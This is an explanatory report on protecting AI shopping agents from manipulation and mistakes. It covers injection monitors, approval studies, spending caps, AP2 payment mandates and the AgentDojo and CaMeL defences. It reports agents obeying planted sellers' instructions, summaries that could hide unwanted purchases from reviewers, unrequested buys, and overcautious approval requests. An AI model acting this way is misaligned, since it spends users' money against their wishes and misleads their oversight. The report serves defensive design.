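Because training is imperfect, developers add a monitor, a second model that watches the agent and can stop it. Operator's monitor examined each screen and paused the agent if it detected a likely injection. OpenAI reported that the monitor caught 99% of 77 attack attempts and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. If the alarms were independent, a shopping trip of 50 screens would have roughly a 15% chance of at least one needless pause. Willison's *Introducing Operator* includes an example in which the monitor stopped Operator because a page contained the apparently harmless sentence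 "I can assist with any user request".

Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest setting for browser agents, checks incoming material for planted instructions and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The classifier matters most when the planted text is well disguised. OpenAI warns that filters on incoming text usually miss more sophisticated attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge.

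The third defence is speed. After testers found new attacks on Operator in one session, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. Before the update, the monitor had been missing about one attack in five. When a criminal is the first to find an attack, some users lose money before the update arrives. Willison welcomed OpenAI's rapid response work because a central provider can watch all its users for new attacks and block them quickly, though he noted that this doesn't help users caught before then.

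### Can anyone solve the problem completely?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the same month David C, the NCSC's technical director, wrote that developers may never be able to prevent it as thoroughly as they can prevent SQL injection. He advised them to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to avoid language models where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

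Both statements are older than the results in the table, but those results don't contradict them. The NCSC argument is about guarantees. A database that receives commands and data separately won't run the data as commands, however many attacks are tried. A trained model may have a good record, but nobody can be sure how it will respond to text unlike anything in the tests. Some agent designs also keep untrusted text away from the agent's decisions, though they limit what the agent can do.

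Shopping agents may not need a guarantee against manipulation. Card companies have never eliminated fraud, but people still use cards because the losses are limited and usually recoverable. A small chance that an agent buys an unwanted $40 bottle of olive oil is tolerable for the same reason, but better training alone won't make it tolerable to run the same risk of an irreversible transfer of someone's savings. OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects customers to fool the worker sometimes, so it caps the refunds.

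### Sellers who persuade without planting instructions

A seller can also influence an agent with flattery, urgency or fear, often legally. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes an artificial market built to study this, with 100 customer agents, which wanted things like restaurant meals or home repairs, and 300 business agents. A customer agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. Because the customers and businesses were invented, the researchers knew what each customer wanted and could calculate how good each purchase was. They tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and several smaller open models.

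The agents had a strong bias towards the first offer they received and tended to accept it without waiting to compare others. Replying quickly therefore gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Sellers could exploit this without saying anything untrue. The agents' bias resembles the one towards the top row in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop.

The researchers then let some businesses manipulate the customers. These businesses invented awards, claimed to have thousands of happy customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or planted instructions. None of this changed Claude Sonnet 4's choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, except against the most aggressive planted instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses when faced with planted instructions. The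 two small models also paid those businesses more when the businesses used only fake awards and claims of popularity.

At least one of these sales tactics, inventing an award, is illegal in many countries. But an agent that pays extra for a fake award will probably also pay extra for a real one that has little to do with the quality of the food. The models are now old. Unlike the simulated sellers, real ones would test many pitches and keep whichever worked best. Microsoft released the code, so others can rerun the market with newer agents.

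A more recent test in the GPT-6 Astra card used a simulated message board with posts urging agents to do things like reveal private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Those requests were plainly improper, and an agent can learn to refuse them. But a quick reply or a glowing description is a normal part of selling, so it gives a monitor for hijacked agents nothing to flag. A simple rule, such as collecting several offers before accepting one, would probably reduce the first-offer bias more than such a monitor would.

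## Does asking the user to approve each purchase work?

Asking for approval prevents some bad purchases, though fewer than developers' figures suggest. By 2026 OpenAI's models asked before 98% to 100% of payments in the company's own tests. But in the best study of ordinary consumers, about a third of those asked to approve an extra purchase they had never requested said yes. Programmers, who face far more approval requests, caught about one dangerous action in seven. Approval is still worthwhile for purchases that are expensive to undo, but for a $5 item it usually takes more attention than it saves.

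### When the agent has to ask

OpenAI based Operator's rules on how much harm each task or action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces part of the agent's standing instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. The instructions required Operator to ask the user just before the last step of anything with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion, an appointment or a message, but not before adding items to a cart. An order for lasagne ingredients would therefore produce one question, at the end. That is reasonable, because an unwanted item in the cart costs nothing until somebody pays for it.

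Operator required the user to watch it on sites where a mistake could do more damage, such as email. It paused if the user went idle or left the page, and resumed when they came back. ChatGPT agent did the same in email and bank accounts, and kept this "watch mode" on for the rest of the task. Operator's users also had to take over for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software.

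OpenAI barred some tasks altogether. Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions and share dealing, and it refused 94% of high-risk requests in a test with invented examples. Its instructions also ruled out alcohol, cigarettes, weapons and gambling. ChatGPT agent, a newer product, refused 97% of requests for things like gambling, but only 89% of requests for things like transfers between accounts, which are the hardest payments to get back. That was slightly worse than two versions of Operator, which had refused 92% and 98% of requests in the second group.

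These rules date from 2025. OpenAI now supplies the approval policy as written instructions with each task, which lets it change the policy quickly. Developers who build products on its models can also adjust the policy, so two shopping agents that run on the same model may ask for approval at different points.

### How often the agent asks

Operator's 92% asking rate came from 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI considers ChatGPT agent's 91% an underestimate, because the test wrongly marked many correct runs as failures. In July 2026 OpenAI published results for its three GPT-5.6 models, which asked before 98%, 98% and 100% of financial transactions. They asked before 93% or 94% of risky actions in general, no better than GPT-5.2. Two of the three did slightly worse on financial transactions than GPT-5.5, which scored 100%, but OpenAI's table doesn't give the number of tasks,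 so such a small difference may be due to chance. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions.

An agent can also ask for approval too often. OpenAI tracks unnecessary approval requests as a fault in its models and categorises them as deceptive behaviour.

OpenAI estimated that approval cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. It didn't explain the estimate, but 90% is close to the rate at which Operator asked, which would make sense if users caught every mistake they were shown. The actual reduction is the asking rate multiplied by the share of those mistakes that users catch. If Operator asks 92% of the time and users catch two thirds of the mistakes they are shown, approval cuts the risk by about 61%. Agents now ask before nearly every payment, so most of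 the remaining weakness is that users miss mistakes.

### What the user can and can't see

A user who reads the approval screen can catch a wrong total, a wrong size, a delivery slot on the wrong day or minced beef in a vegetable lasagne. The screen doesn't show any better or cheaper product that the agent passed over. To notice that, the user would have to repeat the search they wanted to avoid. The people with weaker agents in Anthropic's office market had the same problem.

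Whether approval works also depends on where the information on the screen comes from. The user can rely on a total that comes straight from the shop's checkout, but a summary written by the agent can repeat a mistake in the order or introduce a new one, as when Operator understated the cost of the eggs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that human approval means little unless the person can see independently what the agent did. It adds that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

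Attackers can exploit the approval step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Planted text that makes an agent buy a $40 bottle of olive oil might also make the agent describe the oil as an ingredient when it asks for approval. Users will therefore probably be less likely to catch a manipulated purchase than an ordinary mistake.

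Showing users more detail doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. They missed small but important errors when they read its step-by-step log. The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. The tasks involved answering questions, not shopping. A line such as "I assumed six adult portions" would still be easy to add to a grocery order, and it would at least save the user time.

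### How many bad purchases do people catch?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 US adults who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the user's goals and seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

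One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. Twelve approved $12 of travel insurance that they hadn't requested, and 11 approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, so roughly two thirds stopped each purchase. Nobody's real money was at stake, which may have made people careless. Some may also have decided that insurance was a good idea, which Yan's scoring counts as a failure because the task didn't call for it. An unrequested lounge pass is also easier to spot than a mistake like buying a phone case for last year's model.

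In a second group, of 44 people, an AI model reviewed each action first and sent only the doubtful ones to the user. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions and cut the number of questions from 18 to 10. Half of the group still approved the insurance, and 17 of 44 approved the lounge pass. People weren't noticeably more careful when asked fewer questions, at least in a study that took about 11 minutes.

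The third group, of 35 people, set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. For spending money, 31 chose "ask". When asked, 19 of those 31 approved the insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass, a higher share than in either of the other groups. The groups were small, and some of the strictest people may have chosen "never" and so not seen the question. But even if the other four had all blocked the insurance, 54% of the group would have bought it, compared with 35% of the group asked to approve every action. Choosing "ask" may make people feel that they have already been careful, though the study can't show that.

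### Approval fatigue

Many people stop reading a question when they see the same kind again and again, which researchers call approval fatigue. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which originally asked before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests early in 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August.

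A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking, because most requests are fine. If 2% of an agent's requests are wrong and a careful shopper catches 70% of those, the shopper would still approve 98.6% of all requests.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, gave them coding work and, partway through, swapped one ordinary request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making that check the default, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to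 lose.

People also give agents more freedom over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Part of the rise could be because people who distrusted the tool stopped using it. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, suggests instead that repeated approval can come from habit, tiredness or deadline pressure. Users may not know which explanation applies to them. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people could describe times when they had supervised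 an AI less closely, but often hadn't noticed it as it happened.

All of this evidence comes from coding, and Anthropic warns that its findings may not apply elsewhere. Shoppers have some advantages. They will probably see a few purchase requests a week, while programmers see dozens or hundreds of requests a day, and "$31.43 for eggs" is easier to understand than a line of code. Yan's two thirds is much better than 13.6%. But experienced programmers seem to prefer interrupting bad actions, which works poorly at a checkout. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through an hour of edits and restore the old files, whereas placing an order takes one click. And if the same agent also handles a user's email and calendar, its purchase requests will be mixed in with all the others.

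Claude Code users rejected 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting. A plan leaves more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't show that people caught 13 times as many errors, but it does suggest that they engage with a question when their answer can change something. "Shall I make the spinach lasagne from this shop, for about $52?" may therefore get more thought than a final "Place order?" after the agent has made every choice.

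### When is a question worth asking?

An agent should ask when the loss that the question is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the user's attention:

p × L × r > c

Here p is the chance that the purchase is wrong, L is the money the user couldn't recover from a wrong purchase, r is the chance that the user would catch the mistake when asked, and c is the burden of the interruption. This is a simple version of the expected-utility reasoning that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied to software assistants long before agents could make purchases.

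If a wrong purchase would lose the user $40, and p is 2%, r is 0.7 and c is $0.25, asking prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $40 × 0.7 = $0.56, which is more than the cost of asking. For a $5 item, it prevents only $0.07, so the agent should buy without asking. With these values of p, r and c, the break-even loss is about $18. The table applies the rule to other purchases, using illustrative numbers and keeping c at $0.25.

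| Purchase | p | L | r | Average loss prevented | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar of sauce | 2% | $5 | 0.7 | $0.07 | No |
| $40 item with no returns | 2% | $40 | 0.7 | $0.56 | Yes |
| The same item, with a tired user | 2% | $40 | 0.3 | $0.24 | No |
| $600 headphones with free returns | 2% | $10 of time and trouble | 0.7 | $0.14 | No |
| $400 non-refundable ticket | 2% | $400 | 0.7 | $5.60 | Yes |
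| Complicated basket | 16% | $5 | 0.7 | $0.56 | Yes |

The third row shows the effect of fatigue. If r falls below about 0.31, asking about the $40 item is no longer worthwhile. The testers who missed Anthropic's dangerous command had an r well below that even at the start of a session. The last row uses the error rate of the best agent in JD.com's test. At that rate, showing the user the basket makes sense even when only a few dollars are at risk.

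The cost of attention is a guess, but Yan's study helps estimate it. People who approved everything spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. If an hour of someone's time is worth $30, eight seconds cost about 7 cents and half a minute costs 25 cents. A quick glance would then be just about worth it for the $5 item if it caught 70% of mistakes, which is doubtful.

The rule also leaves out how each question affects the user's attention to later ones. Suppose asking about every jar of sauce lowers the user's chance of catching a mistake on the $400 ticket from 0.7 to 0.6. That drop costs $0.80 on average, more than ten times what a question about sauce saves. An agent should therefore skip unimportant questions so that users read the important ones.

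In practice, p is the hardest number to get, because the agent has to know when it might be wrong. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested 16 AI models on invented clothing purchases and hotel bookings. When the product information was missing or contradictory on the point the shopper cared about, many models bought anyway if their instructions encouraged independence. In 60% of those purchases, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or in conflict. A second, cheaper model that only checked the evidence caught all of them, and sent the user about a quarter as many questions as a policy of always asking. That is promising, but the researchers had created the gaps in the evidence themselves, which made them easier to detect than those on a real product page.

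The timing of the question also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models the time people spend checking an agent's work, finding the error, fixing it and redoing the later steps. The model places checks partway through a long task so that an early mistake doesn't spoil everything after it. The 48 people who tried this finished tasks 13.5% faster on average than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. For a grocery order, that would mean one question after the agent has picked the recipe, because a wrong recipe leads to the wrong ingredients. More questions would defeat the purpose of using an agent. One participant in an earlier round of the study said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

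### Will people want to keep being asked?

Visa expects users to eventually stop approving each purchase. Jack Forestell, its chief product and strategy officer, thinks most purchases will need approval at first, but that after the user has approved a thousand, the agent will ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*). The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* calls the shopper's answer "the whole bet".

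For now, most people would not let an agent buy things without asking them. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would hand over routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. In their own study, 15 people played the part of the shopper and chose how much the agent could do. Even in the most favourable case, with a suitable product, full information, a normal price and free returns, participants withheld automatic buying in 37 of 63 judgments. In most of those, they wanted the agent to ask first. Under the rule above, the agent would often go ahead in such a case, since almost nothing is at risk. Either people overestimate the risk, or they value having the final say for its own sake. A product that ignored the second possibility would annoy many of its users.

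Forestell's prediction could still come true for routine shopping. If a thousand purchases had gone through without a mistake, p would very likely be below 0.3%. At that rate the break-even loss rises from $18 to about $119, so an agent could reasonably stop asking about groceries and headphones but keep asking about a $400 non-refundable ticket. But a thousand approvals are weaker evidence than a thousand correct purchases, because a tired user approves bad purchases too. At three purchases a week, reaching a thousand would also take more than six years, and the provider would have replaced the model many times by then.

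The case for keeping approval is strongest when the user can't get the money back. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show whether the user can undo the action, and that those for irreversible actions carry a stronger warning or require a second approval. Agents can't yet be trusted to hold back on their own in these cases. In tests by Shimizu and colleagues, the models held back from 81% of non-refundable hotel bookings when their instructions were cautious, but from only 10% when the user told them to just buy the best match. Anthropic has gone further than most in replacing approval with automated checks, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Even if a shopper is happy to let an agent buy paper towels unchecked, that experience shows very little about how the agent will handle booking a flight.

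## What limits can be enforced outside the model?

A payment system can reliably limit how much an agent spends, at which shops and for how long. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so they still hold if a web page fools the agent. But code can only check what somebody has recorded as data, so it will approve $88 of groceries even if they are the wrong ones. As of December 2026, limits that users set in advance are more common in published standards and company plans than in the products most people can use.

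### Why a spending cap holds when the agent is fooled

An agent's model can't move money by itself. It produces a request, such as "pay this shop $134", and other software decides whether to carry it out. If that software has a $120 cap, it compares the two amounts and blocks the payment, whether the agent miscounted or followed an instruction on a product page to add a $40 bottle of olive oil.

The code that enforces the spending cap receives only the purchase amount, not the web page, so text in a product review can't make it approve a charge of 134 when the cap is 120. Language models lack this separation between commands and data.

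The cap works only if the agent can't raise it and has no other way to pay. When Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, it used a card saved in his grocery account, so a cap on a separate payment token would have made no difference. A cap on each payment also doesn't limit the total, because an agent limited to $120 per order can place ten orders of $119.

### ChatGPT Wallet, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the Wallet as the first that lets agents pay without access to the real card details and that requires a security check for every purchase. It works through OpenAI's dots, so far only for some US subscribers. A purchase goes like this:

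1. The user adds a card once.
2. The dot finds the products and prepares the order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
4. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what they allowed the agent to buy.
5. The card network issues a payment token, which has its own card number, security code and expiry date.
6. The shop charges the token, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that the charge lands on the real card behind it.

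The order of the steps matters because an attacker who uses planted text to take over the agent before step 4 will find no card number to steal and no token to spend. A later break-in at the shop would expose only the token.

What a thief could do with a stolen token depends on its restrictions. VentureBeat reported that tokens in Instant Checkout, OpenAI's 2025 system for buying inside ChatGPT, worked only for specific merchants and amounts. With such restrictions, if the user approves $52 at one grocer, the payment system can refuse a $92 charge there or any charge elsewhere. For groceries, the limit would need to be slightly above the expected total, because a token for exactly $52 would fail if loose spinach weighed more than expected.

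The fingerprint or face scan stops the agent from approving its own purchases. It also hinders a thief who has broken into the user's account from another device. But it doesn't show that the user read the list.

The Wallet's one firm rule is therefore that an agent needs a new approval for each payment. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to add standing permissions later and plans biometric checks and clear records of authorisation for them.

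### Visa's caps and Mastercard's tokens

When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026, they planned to let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can pay and choose when it needs approval. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that the companies didn't yet know exactly what this would look like for users.

A card network is well placed to enforce the first two limits because it sees the merchant and the amount of every payment. It could also limit payments by type of shop, using the category code that card networks give each merchant. But a "groceries only" rule enforced this way would allow anything a supermarket sells, including wine and gift cards. If a scammer fooled an agent into buying $100 of gift cards at an allowed supermarket, the purchase would stay within the limits on merchant and amount.

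*Inside agentic commerce* (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026) explains that a Mastercard Agentic Token ties an agent to one individual user. In principle, the network can then refuse the token if other software presents it. Recognising legitimate agents should also reduce false alarms. An agent may shop at three in the morning or make several purchases in quick succession, behaviour that systems trained on human shoppers can mistake for a fraud bot's. OpenAI asks shops to help with the same problem by recognising Web Bot Auth, a method for checking signed requests from bots.

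Checking the identity of the agent and the user does not ensure that the agent buys what the user wanted. Reiskind and colleagues, who all work for Mastercard, give the example of a user who asks for the best blue pants under $50. The agent might order teal trousers, or take "pants" in the British sense and order blue underwear. Neither Mastercard's token nor a Visa cap would stop these purchases, because the right agent would be paying for the right user and within the budget.

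### How Google's protocol records permission

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard, unlike ChatGPT Wallet, which is one company's product. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. AP2 lets an agent prove what its user allowed it to buy by showing the shop and the payment company a mandate, which is a digitally signed record of that permission. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if anyone has altered the record.

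The first version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* described. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two:

- The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant. It contains the order itself, including the items and their prices, which the merchant has already signed.
- The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider (the wallet or other company that supplies the payment details), the merchant's payment processor and, where needed, the card network. It names the merchant, the amount and the card, but not the items.

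A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the signed order, links that order to the Payment Mandate. If anyone swaps lentils for beef, the fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one in the Payment Mandate, so the agent can't get approval for one basket and pay for another. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the shopping list, which protects the user's privacy but means the card issuer still can't notice a wrong product.

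When the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it. The agent then passes the details to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that shows them to the user and asks for consent, for example with a fingerprint. AP2 requires this screen to run on ordinary code, without a language model. This removes one weakness of approval requests, because the user sees the merchant's own order and doesn't have to trust the agent's summary. Once the user consents, the trusted surface signs both mandates. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a token, and the merchant checks the Checkout Mandate and takes the payment.

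A user who is away can't see the final basket, so they sign "open" mandates in advance. These set conditions for a purchase, such as buying a certain pair of shoes only if the price drops below $100. Before the user signs, the agent has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it, and should expire as soon as the task allows. A sample mandate for a pair of gold sneakers lasts one hour.

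When the agent finds an order that fits, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact order with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the order against the user's conditions on items and shops. The credential provider and the network check the payment against the conditions on money. If the merchant can't tell whether the order fits, it can ask the user to return and approve it directly.

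| Who signs | User present | User away |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The order | The order |
| User, through the trusted surface | Both mandates, for that exact order | Both open mandates, containing the conditions |
| Agent | Neither mandate | Both closed mandates, for the exact order |

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two ways of producing the "user's signature". The user can sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, or the agent provider can sign for the user after getting consent on its own screen. The second is simpler to set up, but shops and payment companies then have to trust the provider's statement that the user agreed. If the user later blames the provider's agent for a bad purchase, the provider will have produced much of the evidence.

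AP2's defence against repeat purchases also has a gap. Suppose a user allows one purchase of concert tickets for up to $1,000, and planted text persuades the agent to buy them twice. AP2 relies mainly on ordinary code in the shopping agent, which must not sign a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers and networks may refuse overlapping orders too, but version 0.2 doesn't require them to, so the cap may depend entirely on the shopping agent's code.

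### A $120 grocery permission, tested on three orders

Suppose a user tells an agent: "Keep us in groceries from Shop A or Shop B, for up to $120 a week. We don't eat meat." The user signs a permission that lasts four weeks. The types of limit in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can express most of the part about money:

- Allowed payees: Shop A and Shop B.
- Amount range: up to $120 per order.
- Recurrence: weekly, at most four times.
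- Budget: $480 in total.

The agent spends $104 in the first week. The table shows three possible orders from Shop A for the second week, each placed a week after the first.

| Second order | Up to $120? | Running total up to $480? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $94 of pasta, vegetables and cheese | Yes | Yes, $198 | Allowed |
| The same basket plus a $40 bottle of olive oil | No, $134 | Yes, $238 | Refused |
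| An $88 basket that includes minced beef | Yes | Yes, $192 | Allowed |

The second order fails even if planted text has completely taken over the agent. The credential provider doesn't release a token and returns a signed receipt with the reason. The agent can try again with a smaller basket. However, if the original groceries had cost $75, the oil would have brought the total to only $115 and the order would have gone through. A cap limits how much an attacker can take, but it doesn't protect the money below the cap. If nobody looked at the deliveries for four weeks, the user could lose the whole $480.

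"Up to $120 a week" is also harder to write as code than it looks. AP2's weekly setting requires a minimum gap between orders, so it would block a $30 top-up on Thursday after a $70 shop on Monday, even though they total only $100. The budget doesn't solve this, because it is a running total that never resets. The user could instead sign a one-week permission with a $120 budget and no minimum gap, which would allow the top-up but require a new signature every week.

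Code can also contain mistakes. AP2's table defines the maximum in the amount range as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who read a maximum of 12000 as dollars instead of cents would turn a $120 cap into a $12,000 one. Unlike a model's susceptibility to deception, this kind of fault shows up in a simple test, such as sending an order for $121 and checking whether the system refuses it.

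### What the signature on the beef order proves

The third order passes every payment check. The shop is on the list, the amount is under the cap and all the signatures are valid. The order is wrong only because it includes beef for people who don't eat meat, and the payment limits have no field for dietary restrictions.

The Checkout Mandate can help because the merchant can see the items. In version 0.2, the user can list acceptable products by their item codes, and the merchant has to refuse anything else. This works well for a request like "these shoes, in red or blue" but badly for groceries, because there is no "food" or "no meat" category and the user would have to approve a list of perhaps dozens of products. Each list also covers only one order, so a weekly shop would need a new list every week even though the payment permission can repeat.

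AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so they could add one that excludes any product the shop labels as meat or fish. The merchant's code would then reject the minced beef, and could also reject the jar of vegetable sauce with anchovies if the shop had entered the ingredients correctly. Code can check much more than the price if shops record the relevant facts in a standard form.

But the agent also drafts the mandate. If it leaves out "we don't eat meat", the user has to notice that the limit is missing, which is probably harder than spotting minced beef in a basket. If the user misses the omission and signs, the protocol will enforce the incomplete mandate.

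A valid AP2 signature proves that the user, or the provider on their behalf, agreed to certain conditions and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the conditions matched what the user had in mind, or that the agent understood the request. AP2's documentation therefore claims too much when it presents "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as an answer to agents that misinterpret requests. Its claim about manipulated agents is easier to defend, because it is only that the limits bound the worst outcome.

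The record could still help to settle a dispute, because the user and the provider can both see whether the mandate included the ban on meat. If it did and the merchant sold the beef anyway, the merchant's check failed. If it didn't, the mistake happened earlier, when the agent turned the conversation into conditions. Somebody would also need to keep the conversation to show what the user originally asked for. Whether this evidence gets the money back depends on the card network's rules.

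### Rules that need another model

Some instructions can't be expressed as a list of amounts and item codes. A human assistant would understand "Don't buy anything my mother would find tacky", but no payment system could enforce it.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two controls that sit closer to the agent. Custom Rules let users set preferences for how a dot acts, and a separate check runs before the dot takes an action. A shopper might use a rule to tell the dot to ask for approval before buying from an unfamiliar shop, or not to buy meat.

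Applying a rule written in everyday language takes judgment. For example, it may be unclear whether a ban on meat covers chicken stock, or whether a new branch of a known chain counts as an unfamiliar shop. If a shop hasn't recorded the answer as data, a person or a language model has to decide. A model can get this wrong even if it runs separately from the agent and is used only for checking.

Separating the checker from the agent still helps, because the agent may have spent an hour reading product pages, some of which may contain planted text. A checker that receives only the user's request, the rules and the final basket gives an attacker far fewer ways to influence it. Unlike the payment system, it can also compare "we don't eat meat" with "minced beef, 500 g". If the checker has to read the same product pages as the agent, or runs on a closely related model, one page might mislead both.

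Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. If a similar check performed as well on shopping, it would miss about 110 of 1,000 hijacked agents each trying to make a $600 purchase against a $120 cap. Working code for the cap would refuse all 1,000 purchases. But the cap would not stop an agent from putting beef in a vegetarian's $88 basket, a mistake that even an imperfect model would probably catch most of the time.

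A sensible design uses both models and code, and gives code the final control over spending. A model can turn "up to $120 a week from these two shops" into numbers and names, which the user confirms on a screen that the model doesn't control. From then on, code applies those limits to every payment. A second model checks the basket for meat and asks the user when it isn't sure, but it can't raise the cap or add a shop. If a seller's page misleads both models, the agent can still buy the wrong food, but it can't spend more than $120 that week.

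## How much usefulness do the safeguards cost?

Depending on their design, safeguards can remove anywhere from none to nearly all of an agent's usefulness. In tests that measure both completed tasks and successful attacks, the strictest designs blocked every attack but also stopped the agent from completing half or more of its tasks. A few designs from 2026 blocked almost all attacks with no measurable loss of usefulness. Safety steps probably contributed little to the best-known commercial failure, OpenAI's Instant Checkout.

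A safeguard can cost the user something in four ways:

- The agent refuses the task. Operator's instructions ruled out alcohol, so it couldn't add a bottle of wine to the lasagne order.
- The user spends time on approvals, about eight seconds each in Yan's study.
- The task fails because a defence removed something the agent needed. A filter that throws away a suspicious page may throw away the delivery slots too.
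- A shop or a fraud filter blocks a purchase that the user really wanted.

Researchers can measure the first three in a simulated shop. Blocking by shops and banks happens in the real market, and there are few figures on it.

### Counting tasks and attacks together

An agent that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the rate at which attacks succeed means little without the rate at which the agent completes its tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most later work uses to measure both. The test has 97 tasks in a mock office, chat system, travel agency and bank, which are paired with attacks to make 629 security cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while planted text tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker.

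One early defence, the tool filter, made the agent choose its tools before it read anything untrusted. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The filter works well when the user's task only requires reading and the attack requires sending something. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. This is usually true of shopping, because an agent that buys groceries needs the payment tool.

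A separate detector of planted text raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Several other defences increased the number of completed tasks, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's request.

### How CaMeL keeps a web page from choosing actions

CaMeL is a 2025 design from a team that included some of AgentDojo's creators. It splits the agent between two models, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain. For a grocery order it would work roughly like this:

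1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program: search for each ingredient, pick the cheapest one that fits, add it to the basket, pay.
2. A second model, which can't take any actions, reads the product pages and returns values such as a price or an item code.
3. The program stores those values in variables that the planning model never sees.
4. Before each sensitive action, ordinary code checks where the values came from and whether the policy allows their use.

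A line on a product page such as "also buy this olive oil" can't add a step, because the program already exists. It can still corrupt a value, for example by causing the second model to identify an overpriced sauce as the cheapest. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this limit in 2024, using the example of a hotel listing whose text gets the hotel recommended.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other teams have found much larger losses. In *AgentSys* (2026), the undefended agent completed 63.5% of tasks and CaMeL completed less than half as many. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks, it blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of tasks, about half as many as with the policy checks off. These tests used different models and tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the policy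 checks account for much of the loss.

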